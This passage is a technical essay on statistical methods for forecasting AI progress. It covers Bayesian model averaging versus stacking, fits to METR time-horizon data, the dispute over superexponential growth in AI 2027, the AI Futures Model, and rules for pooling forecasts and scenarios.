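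A model's weight also depends on the priors on its parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose value probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 hardly changes the fitted curve, but divides the model's weight by about ten. The BIC formula hides this choice by building in a standard prior.

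Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the candidate curves is true. If none is, the weight still ends up on the curve closest to the truth as data accumulate. This is awkward because nobody believes that AI progress exactly follows a straight line or a parabola.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. The forecaster hides one data point, fits every curve to the others, and notes the probability density that each curve gives to the hidden point. After doing this for every point, the forecaster chooses the weights that give the mixture the best average log score:

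maximise (1/n) Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | the other data) )

Bayesian averaging and stacking can give very different weights. In an invented example with 36 data points, curve A gives a density of 0.4 to 20 points and 0.1 to the other 16, and curve B does the reverse. Bayesian averaging in effect multiplies the densities, which favours A by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. Stacking gives A a weight of only 59%, because a mixture of the two curves predicts better than either alone.

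Stacking doesn't require any of the curves to be true, but it does require the hidden points to resemble the future. Predicting a hidden 2024 model from those of 2023 and 2025 tests how well a curve interpolates, whereas a forecaster wants to know how well it extrapolates. A fairer test hides every model after a given date, but with twelve models this leaves only a handful of forecasts to score. A stacking weight is a share that would have worked well in the past, not the probability that a scenario holds.

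### How little a dozen models can settle

Nine of the notable models listed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set a record when they came out, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. In a rough calculation with their scores and release dates, replacing a single line with two lines that join in April 2024 reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.176 to 0.029. The BIC gap is nearly 12, which gives odds of over 300 to 1 for a bend and seems decisive.

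But all this evidence comes from GPT-4. The other eight models lie close to one straight line, so without GPT-4 there is no reason to add a bend. GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above that line, and the comparison depends on whether it was an outlier or the end of a slower trend. Older models help answer this, but no formula applied to these nine models alone can. The BIC also treats the errors as independent, although several of the nine models come from one company and build on one another.

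METR's data have a similar problem, even though each model attempts many tasks. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, fitted four shapes to them: a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, which is exponential growth, two curves that can rise faster, and one that levels off. The analysis found that all four fit about equally well. They disagree about when AI systems will complete half of the tasks that take a person a given time:

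| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the analysis used only the newer data, and guessed that the best fits to all the data since 2019 would be the exponential and a slightly steeper power law. A refit to all the data again found little difference between the curves, though no smooth curve fit a kink in the series well.

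Tomas Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, added a curve with a kink and found that the kink fit best in early 2024. Stacking gave the kinked curve a weight of 64% and the straight line 36%, which he calls a lean, not a clear win. His slope rises nearly eightfold at the kink, whereas METR and Epoch AI find that it roughly doubles, so even the lean may depend on a few early models.

The case for a plateau is weaker than its fit suggests. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a model with S-shaped growth to the same series and forecasts that capabilities will soon level off. The S-shape had by far the smallest error of the three shapes the paper tried, and a smaller error than METR's exponential. But the paper measured the error on the same data it used for fitting, and it concedes that the comparison with METR isn't rigorous because its own model has more parameters.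 It also assumes that progress levels off unless a significant breakthrough occurs, and the forecast plateau comes mainly from that assumption.

The data points are also uncertain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve nearly all the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the public data with a different model of task success, which predicts the results better than METR's method and changes the horizons. One of the original METR paper's main authors thinks that many people overstate how precise the measurements are, according to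 a note on their limitations that METR published (2026).

The curves are still useful for showing which scenarios are consistent with past data. The ones above rule out almost nothing except scenarios in which growth has already slowed to below exponential, and even that depends on the choice of curve, since an S-curve also fits. When the data are this weak, the final weights will stay close to the priors, and it is more honest to state the priors than to report a BIC.

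### One series, three doubling times

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a separate doubling time for each of three periods. The last column below applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
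| 2019 | 196 days | ×3.6 | August 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | ×6.9 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | ×17 | February 2027 |

The later correction of up to 20% equals a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the shortest doubling time by only a few days.

Each row is an exponential fit, and the straight line fits well enough in each. But choosing a window is a judgement about trend breaks. Forecasters who use only the models since 2024 believe that a break happened and will last, while those who use the whole series believe that fast and slow periods will average out.

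*METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong essay, predicts that the fast period will end in 2026 or 2027. Like Hobbs and colleagues, it expects that companies won't be able to keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models, once it makes up a large part of the budget. By then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have made horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, and they would stay that far ahead even if the doubling time returned to seven months.

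A reader of the essay pointed out that the horizon at 80% success already looked like this pattern: flat after GPT-4, steep while reinforcement learning grew, and back to the earlier slope after o3. The horizon at 50% success showed no such slowdown. Both measures come from the same tests and had previously moved together, so noise in the recent 50% estimates is one possible explanation for the difference.

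Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, has a rule for choosing the window, which is to use the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five years ahead. The rule makes sense if fast and slow periods each last a year or two. The present rate is then a good guide to next year but a poor one to 2031, by which time several such periods may have passed. A forecaster can also make each doubling time a component and shift weight from the shortest to the longest as the forecast horizon grows.

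### The break of April 2024

The present rate in the worked example came from Epoch AI's two-line fit of the ECI, which bends in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a bend at the same date on their own scale, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A single line through the same frontier rises by 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data to find out how far to trust such a result. They simulated benchmark scores for AI models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, fitted two joined lines, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was at least twice the first. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half that level to four times that level. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely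 detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

The false alarms limit how much a detection can move the weights. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a false-alarm rate of 38% means a detection would be at most 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely after a break as without one, about the same as a BIC gap of 2. A forecaster who started at 20% for a break would end at about 40%, or at 64% with the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%. The real acceleration was 1.95-fold, just below the method's threshold of two.

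METR's series sped up at about the same time, but it covers many of the same models. The fit alone would justify only moderate confidence in the break. The best reason to believe in it is that it has a known cause, reasoning training, even if the fitted date is a few months too early.

Fitting two lines instead of one makes little difference to a short forecast. The single line's slope is 80% of the slope after the break, or about 12 ECI points a year instead of 15, and both rates belong to the present-rate scenario of the worked example. But over three years the fits differ by 0.42 units, and by Ho and colleagues' conversion the horizon would then be nearly five times longer with two lines than with one.

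The backtest from September 2024 had too little data for this method to determine both the date of the break and the new slope. The break was about five months old by then, but only two models on the list of notable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had set records since. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, and the first of these came out that same month. Even with a perfect fitting method, a forecaster would have needed news from inside the laboratories.

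### Bends that lie ahead

Scaling laws can bend too. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a formula for curves made of several straight stretches (on logarithmic axes) with smooth bends between them. With one bend, it reads

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of error, x is an input such as compute, and a is the level the error never falls below. The bend is at x = d. When x is far below d, the bracket is almost 1, and the part of the error above a falls as x^(−c₀). When x is far above d, that part falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)), so improvement after the bend is faster if c₁ is positive and slower if it is negative. The number f sets how gradual the bend is.

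The formula describes past bends well but seldom predicts one, because a sharp bend has almost no effect on the data that come before it. Suppose c₁ is 0.3 and the data reach halfway to the bend. If the bend is gradual, with f = 1, the bracket has already lowered the error by 11%, which careful measurements could detect. If it is sharp, with f = 0.1, the bracket has lowered the error by only about 0.003%, too little to detect in data with any real scatter. The data then fit equally well whatever the values of c₁ and d, even if c₁ is zero, which means there is no bend.

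So a forecaster can hope to foresee a gradual slowdown, such as one from slowly falling returns to compute, but not a sudden one. These laws also concern inputs, which researchers can vary in experiments, whereas they have to wait for new data to test a trend over time.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

Some of the best-known AI forecasts depend on the choice between exponential growth and superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its timelines model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best engineers at a leading company much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, with a weight of 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential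 growth, and 10% on slower growth.

In the superexponential case, the horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each further doubling took 10% less time than the last. The times form a geometric series, so n doublings take

t = T (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where T is 4.5 months. Solving for n and doubling the starting horizon H₀ that many times gives

H(t) = H₀ (1 − 0.1 t/T)^(−6.58)

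The bracket reaches zero at t = T/0.1, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts the same way.

| Time from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

The curves differ by only a fifth after one year, but by a factor of about 155 after three years. The 45% weight therefore has little effect on a forecast for next year but almost entirely determines one for the end of the decade.

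The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the date of the infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so starting at a billionth of a second would give the same date. The model's builders answered that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI systems are, so a lower start must come with a slower first doubling. That is consistent with the curve, since by the 10% rule a start at 15 nanoseconds would put the infinity about 160 years later. But it also shows that the date depends almost entirely on two numbers, the present doubling time and the 10%. In the original model, the builders treated the 10% as certain and gave no derivation for it.

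titotal also examined the reasons for choosing this curve. One was that companies had been releasing their models sooner after training. This makes recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against an acceleration, and Eli Lifland, one of the builders, agreed to remove the argument. Another was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which many other curves fit equally well. A third was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. With a 10% reduction per doubling, the later step should take about 60% as long as the earlier one. titotal doubts this for people and even more for language models, which learn from examples, because examples of short tasks are far more common.

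Hilton argued that a superexponential fit to the METR data deserves a weight of no more than about 5%. He expects growth to become superexponential eventually, when AI systems speed up AI research, but thinks that current measurements contain almost no information about this. Growth in reinforcement learning explains the recent steep stretch, and that growth has to slow down. Past stretches of fast growth may be evidence of how often such new techniques arrive, but the shape of the latest one is not. There is also a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. A task twice as long gives feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice the compute, and compute has grown exponentially.

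One of the model's builders replied that he mostly agreed about the data, but that the weight came from conceptual reasons. He finds it very hard to believe that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks would take as much extra compute as going from one hour to ten. He reasons that someone who can make steady progress on a problem for a million years already has the skills to continue. The builders list these skills as planning, splitting up problems, and noticing mistakes, and expect them to carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

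They also argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, the curve must reach infinity at a finite point, which no exponential does.

The weak point is reliability. A critic in the same discussion noted that an AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row only 90% of the time. If longer tasks always bring more chances to fail, the success rate eventually drops below any threshold, and the horizon stays finite. The builders have partly conceded this. Whether the builders are right depends on how success is defined, such as whether the AI has to match people's speed, rather than on any measurement so far.

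Even if the argument about infinity is correct, it implies only that the curve must steepen at some point. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but the 10% rule makes it start at 15 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

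Hilton therefore has the better argument about the fit, and the builders can justify a larger weight only if they present it as a prior. Their conceptual reasons are plausible for very long tasks but have little bearing on the next few doublings. After the dispute, however, the builders said they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

Hilton has since found a reason to doubt his position. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that in mathematics, AI systems progressed in yearly steps from problems that take an expert about five seconds to problems that take one minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes. Brown extended this tenfold yearly growth and didn't expect AI to solve anything like a Millennium Prize Problem, among the hardest open questions in the field, until perhaps 2028. He says it happened much sooner. If a careful study confirmed the acceleration, Hilton would count it as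 substantial evidence against his theoretical argument. Hilton warns that announcements of solved problems are a biased sample, because nobody announces the failures. A reader who checked Epoch AI's index for mathematics found no clear acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

A model of what drives progress calculates progress from its causes, so unlike a curve, it has to include a reason for any bend in the trend. Whitfill and colleagues' compute model is a simple example. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the AI 2027 model that December, is much larger. It forecasts when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff, will arrive and what will happen afterwards.

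The calculation for the Automated Coder goes roughly as follows:

1. Project the inputs: compute for training, compute for experiments, and the number of researchers. Their growth slows as investment, chips, power and recruitment run into limits.
2. Turn human work, AI work and experiments into better algorithms, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find.
3. Multiply training compute by the quality of the algorithms to get "effective compute", the A × C of Whitfill and colleagues.
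4. Read the time horizon off effective compute. Each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed percentage less or more effective compute than the last, so the user can choose exponential or superexponential growth.
5. Feed the improved AI systems back into step 2, where they speed up the coding.
6. Stop when the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster has chosen for an Automated Coder.

The model repeats this many times, each time with parameter values drawn at random from the forecaster's distributions. The results form a distribution of arrival dates.

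After the Automated Coder, the limit on progress becomes "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researcher at this too. What follows depends on whether AI systems improve their taste faster than good ideas run out. With Lifland's median parameters they don't, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of progress. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and AI systems then improve very quickly even without more compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusts this part of the model less than the dates for automated coding.

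Unlike METR's trend line, the model uses its inputs to estimate when a shortage of compute will slow progress and when AI will speed it up by accelerating research. A forecaster can also change one input, for example to represent a government limit on compute, and see what happens to the rest.

The price is a large number of assumptions. AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values have a basis in data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Comparing the new model with the old one shows how much this matters. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth in both, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

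| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI systems before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

According to the project, the improved modelling changed its views more than all the new evidence did. A programming error accounts for part of the two years. The old model was supposed to start from a 1.1-fold speed-up of research and reach 8.5-fold with the superhuman coder. Halfway there in effective compute, the builders intended a speed-up of 1.87-fold, but the code made it 3.06-fold.

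Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from two guesses, one of which is the shape of the horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If growth is exponential but the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, the date is 2030. So the forecast still depends on the disputed choice of curve, but this is harder to see inside the model.

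The other is the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. For the superhuman coder of the 2025 model, one forecaster had chosen six weeks and Lifland ten years, a difference of more than six doublings. That difference moves the forecast date by almost four years if each doubling takes seven months, and by about two years if it takes four. No benchmark can show in advance which horizon is enough, because the only sure way to find out is to automate the coding.

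### Three anchors instead of one

In August 2026 the project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses the leading company's annual revenue, which in the data so far has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster extends this relation and guesses what revenue the company would have just after automating its coding. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters also expect revenue growth, now tenfold a year, to slow, and they used a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

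The other anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the natural quantity to extend is the uplift minus 1. The project's simple version assumes that this grows exponentially. If the uplift is now u, its target is U and the doubling time is T, the wait is

T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The table varies one of these guesses at a time.

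| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |

The main advantage of this anchor is that the target matters much less than it does for the time horizon. The uncertainty is instead about present uplift, on which forecasters can at least collect data, though the data so far conflict. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The employees' figure is probably too high, since developers in the earlier trial badly misjudged their own speed. A constant exaggeration wouldn't distort the doubling time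 much, but one that grows with enthusiasm for each new model would.

The full model runs separately with each anchor, then combines the three distributions in a weighted mixture. Each of the three forecasters sets their own weights, and uplift gets the most weight. They prefer uplift to the time horizon because its target is clearer and its trend is closer to a plain exponential. The time horizon is easier to measure and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. As in Epoch AI's 2023 review, the weights express trust in methods that could all be right, not probabilities of mutually exclusive futures.

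Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors independently gave him almost the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than he took it to be, because all three runs share the same projections of compute and staff, the same feedback from AI to research, and the same person's guesses. If the compute projection is too high, for example, all three dates are too early. The project's members also admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already believed, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his parameters.

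### From simulations to weights

Models like this one forecast milestones, but a forecaster can also use them to weight scenarios. Each simulation contains a whole path of progress, and a scenario's weight is the share of paths whose average rate falls in its interval. If 80 of 1,000 simulated paths average more than 22.5 ECI points a year, the doubled-rate scenario gets a weight of 8% from this model.

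The August version treats the ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, currently rising by 15 points a year. In the model, the ECI departs from this trend only when an input or the feedback from AI changes. The project expects its main measures to look roughly exponential until an Automated Coder is close, which for the ECI means a roughly straight line. The model therefore supports giving the present rate most of the weight over the next few months, and moving weight towards faster progress in the years when Automated Coders arrive in its simulations.

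The project now forecasts what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so none of the simulated paths includes a pause by law or agreement. The forecaster has to estimate the probability of a pause separately and scale the other weights down so that the total is still 100%.

The share of simulations also measures only the uncertainty that the builders put in. With Lifland's parameters, the original AI 2027 model gave the superhuman coder about a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The figure fell to about 30% after the builders dealt with the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few they had found themselves. More runs of the first version would still have given about 55%. Lifland allows for such mistakes by making his own forecast later than the model's.

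## Combining the components and reporting the result

A forecaster who has components and weights still needs a rule for merging them. One such rule is the mixture formula, which statisticians call the linear pool. The two main alternatives are the logarithmic pool and quantile averaging. In the worked example, all three give a best guess of about 165, but the chance of an ECI score above 172 is about 15% under the linear pool and about 1% under the other two.

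### Three rules, one example

For any score, the linear pool's probability of ending below that score is the weighted average of the components' probabilities.

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities, each raised to the power of its weight:

p(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × …

The forecaster then scales the result so that the total probability is one. Because the rule multiplies probabilities, a component that gives an outcome almost no probability pulls the product towards zero, however probable it is under another.

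Quantile averaging takes the weighted average of the components' values at each percentile. For example, the 95th percentiles of the four components are 161.5, 165.8, 171.0 and 181.9. Their weighted average, 170.4, becomes the 95th percentile of the combined forecast.

The review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) notes that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution. Its mean is the weighted average of the components' means, here 165.4, and its standard deviation is the weighted average of their standard deviations, here 3. The logarithmic pool gives the same distribution when all the standard deviations are equal, as they are here.

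| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool and quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 155.7 | 160.5 |
| Median | 164.8 | 165.4 |
| 95th percentile | 178.3 | 170.4 |
| Standard deviation | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a score below 160 | 19% | 3.5% |
| Chance of a score above 172 | 15% | 1.4% |
| Log score if the result is 166 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Log score if the result is 177 | −3.9 | −9.4 |

The alternatives to the mixture remove the disagreement between scenarios, which accounted for nearly four fifths of the mixture's variance. If the rate of progress doubled, these methods, including averaging the four scenarios' quantiles, would do worse than the single trend line, which scored −8.7.

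The logarithmic pool and the quantile average differ when the components have different widths. Suppose the doubled-rate component has a standard deviation of 6, which is reasonable for a scenario with no upper limit. The chance of a score above 172 is then 13% under the linear pool, 2.9% under quantile averaging and 0.6% under the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool gives a wide component less influence, so being less sure how far an acceleration would go lowers the probability it assigns to a high score.

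### Scenarios are not opinions

If exactly one scenario will hold, the linear pool follows from the laws of probability:

P(score > 172) = Σᵢ P(scenario i) × P(score > 172 if scenario i holds)

The doubled rate has a 15% chance, and if it happens, a score above 172 has a 95% chance. Together, these figures imply at least a 14% chance of a score above 172, so reporting 1.4% contradicts them.

Several people's forecasts of the same quantity differ from scenarios because they don't describe alternative worlds, and each person may know something the others don't. Suppose tomorrow's temperature depends on two independent influences and some noise, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster observes the first influence and the other observes the second. Each can give a forecast with a variance of 2 that is calibrated, meaning that outcomes happen as often as the forecast implies. With equal weights,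 the linear pool has an average variance of 2.5, but the squared error of its mean averages only 1.5. The quantile average has a variance of 2, which is closer to that error. Someone who knew both influences could give a forecast with a variance of 1.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that a linear pool is too wide whenever its components differ and each has the right width. The theorem doesn't count against mixing scenarios, because it concerns components that have the right width over all occasions. The present-rate component has the right width only when the present rate continues. Over all occasions it is much too narrow, and mixing in the other scenarios adds the width it lacks.

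The better rule for combining opinions depends on how overconfident people are. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the quantile average always has the same mean as the linear pool and a smaller variance, and Wang and colleagues report that the results favoured averaging quantiles overall. *Learning to forecast* (2022), a paper on a forecasting course, points out that the narrower distribution helps when individual forecasts are calibrated but can hurt when they are overconfident. The course averaged quantiles partly because participants submitted only quantiles.

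Experts are often overconfident, and the average of their quantiles can be too. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested the quantile average on 49 studies of expert judgement. A test at the 5% level rejected its statistical accuracy in 28 of them, while an accurate method should fail in only two or three by chance. Its distributions were also the most informative, meaning the most concentrated, of those he compared.

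Forecasters have shown similar overconfidence about AI. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, reports that superforecasters expected a benchmark score to rise from 44% to 57%. It reached 68%, a level they had rated extremely unlikely. Together with Cooke's result, this miss makes the linear pool the safer choice for opinions about AI as well, though one miss doesn't establish a rate of overconfidence.

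### Steinhardt's lessons on mixing

The simplest way to combine several people's intervals is to average the lower ends and average the upper ends. In their lecture notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Jacob Steinhardt and Meena Jagadeesan warn that the result can be too narrow, particularly when the intervals don't overlap. They recommend treating each interval as a distribution and mixing the distributions. They also warn against simulating the mixture by drawing a value from every distribution and averaging the draws, because the average hides the disagreement.

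The textbook chapter cites Steinhardt on mixtures, but its example doesn't match what a mixture would give. One method predicts 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, another predicts 1.5 to 2, and the chapter suggests that a combined model might give 2 to 3 years with wider uncertainty. Averaging the endpoints gives a similar range, 2.25 to 3. If both original ranges are 80% intervals of normal distributions and the methods count equally, the mixture has only about a 10% chance of a value between 2 and 3 years, because those values fall in the gap between the two ranges. The mixture's 80% interval runs from 1.6 to 3.8 years.

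The notes also advise weighting opinions by their precision. When several independent, unbiased estimates concern the same number, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², so the most precise estimate counts most. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan tend towards the milder 1/σ because real errors are rarely independent, though they aren't confident that this is right. Either rule would be a mistake for scenarios, because knowing very precisely what the ECI would do in a stall doesn't make a stall more probable.

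Trimming, which discards the most extreme estimates before averaging, has the same limitation. Applied to scenarios, it would remove the stall and the doubled rate, which are the reason for making a mixture. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* compares several averages on five questions that students had answered. The plain mean did better than 91.5% of the students, the trimmed mean better than 86.4% and the median better than 68.4%, but five questions are too few to rank the three methods.

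### The case for averaging odds

For yes-or-no questions, many forecasters average log odds instead of probabilities. They convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. This is equivalent to using the logarithmic pool on two outcomes. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

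*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to the other two. Averaging log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The figures can be scaled up to total 100%, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

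The same defect appears in the ECI example. Averaging the components' log odds on whether the score is above 172 gives 0.5%, but the logarithmic pool over all possible scores gave 1.4% for the same event.

The best arguments for averaging odds concern people with different amounts of information. A reader of the essay simulated experts who all follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later tend to have more extreme probabilities, and averaging log odds gives these more influence. In the simulations, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The reader also reports that on Metaculus, log-odds averages and medians consistently beat averaged probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. Another reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten.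 Their average probability is one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

Each component in a mixture of scenarios describes what follows if its scenario comes true. The component that gives a high probability is therefore not confused, unlike the one person in the lottery example who disagrees with the nine who are right. Even prominent advocates of averaging odds would average probabilities instead when the models make mutually exclusive assumptions.

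A forecaster can use both methods at different stages. Estimates of a scenario's probability may come from several sources. Suppose the doubled-rate scenario has a probability of 7% based on precedent, 8% based on a simulation and 15% based on an expert survey. Averaging the probabilities gives 10.0%, and averaging the log odds gives 9.5%. Either figure will do as the scenario's weight. The forecaster should then use the linear pool to combine the scenarios, a step at which the choice of rule changed the answer tenfold.

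### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Giving those three sources equal weight may look lazy, since one of them is presumably better than the others. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast. For two unbiased forecasts with independent errors, the weight of the first should be

w₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. Yet in practice simple averages keep beating weights estimated from past performance. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that Stock and Watson coined in 2004. In the M4 competition, a contest on forecasting many thousands of data series, a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly data.

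The usual explanation is that the best weights are unknown and estimating them adds error. Suppose two forecasts of the ECI have typical errors of 3 and 3.5 points. The best weight for the first is 58%, which gives an error variance of 5.19. Equal weights give 5.31, or 2.4% more. If the forecaster estimates the weights from ten past forecasts, chance makes the estimated weight vary by about 15 percentage points either way, and the error variance is about 9% above the minimum. The forecaster needs roughly 40 past forecasts before estimated weights do as well as equal ones. This calculation favors estimated weights, because it assumes the forecaster already knows the errors are independent.

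According to Smith and Wallis (2009), as summarised in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal, because there is then little to gain from estimating them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that trend breaks make estimated weights unstable, a problem that also affects weights based on experts' records.

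*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a rival explanation. It argues that estimation error in the component models is so large that it can hide even large differences between weights. The two explanations differ on whether estimated weights do any harm, but under either one, a short record can't show that the weights help.

*Combining Forecasts*, a paper published by the British government, describes a practical compromise in which the team fitted a normal distribution to each model's forecast and mixed the distributions with equal weights. The team planned to switch to weights based on past performance, for example by the stacking method of Yao and colleagues, once it had enough forecasts to compare with the data.

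AI forecasters are still in the first of these stages, because few of the rival models have even ten resolved forecasts. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for surveys, models and other sources that answer the same question, but not for scenarios. The puzzle is about forecasts of the same quantity. With scenarios, as with the IPCC's emissions families, equal weights make the probabilities depend on how someone happened to divide the list.

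### Counting the same evidence twice

Equal weights work badly even for opinions when some are copies of others. Wang and colleagues observe that combining forecasts helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which rarely happens because forecasters mostly use similar methods and overlapping data.

The general version of Bates and Granger's formula allows for this by using the correlations between errors. For example, suppose three forecasts are equally accurate, but two have errors with a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent of both. Equal weights give the correlated pair 67% of the total. The best weights give the pair 51%, almost as if it were a single forecast, and the third 49%.

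Nobody can estimate such correlations from a handful of AI forecasts, but a forecaster can often see where their reasoning overlaps. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines and sides with Eli Lifland's later dates. Someone who averaged Alexander, Lifland and the AI Futures Model as three separate opinions would be counting much of the same reasoning three times.

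Forecasters should correct for overlap between reference classes, but a new fact can improve a forecast far more than better weights. *Combining forecasts*, a LessWrong post that also comes from Steinhardt's teaching, estimates the probability that a memoir called *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a given week. It combines four reference classes, including books that had been in the top three the week before and books that had been first. The second class lies inside the first and mostly repeats its information, so the post reduces the second's weight, which moves the forecast from 34% to 36%. A colleague noticed that autobiographies tend to stay near the top and that this one had been well received, gave a probability well above 50%, and turned out to be right.

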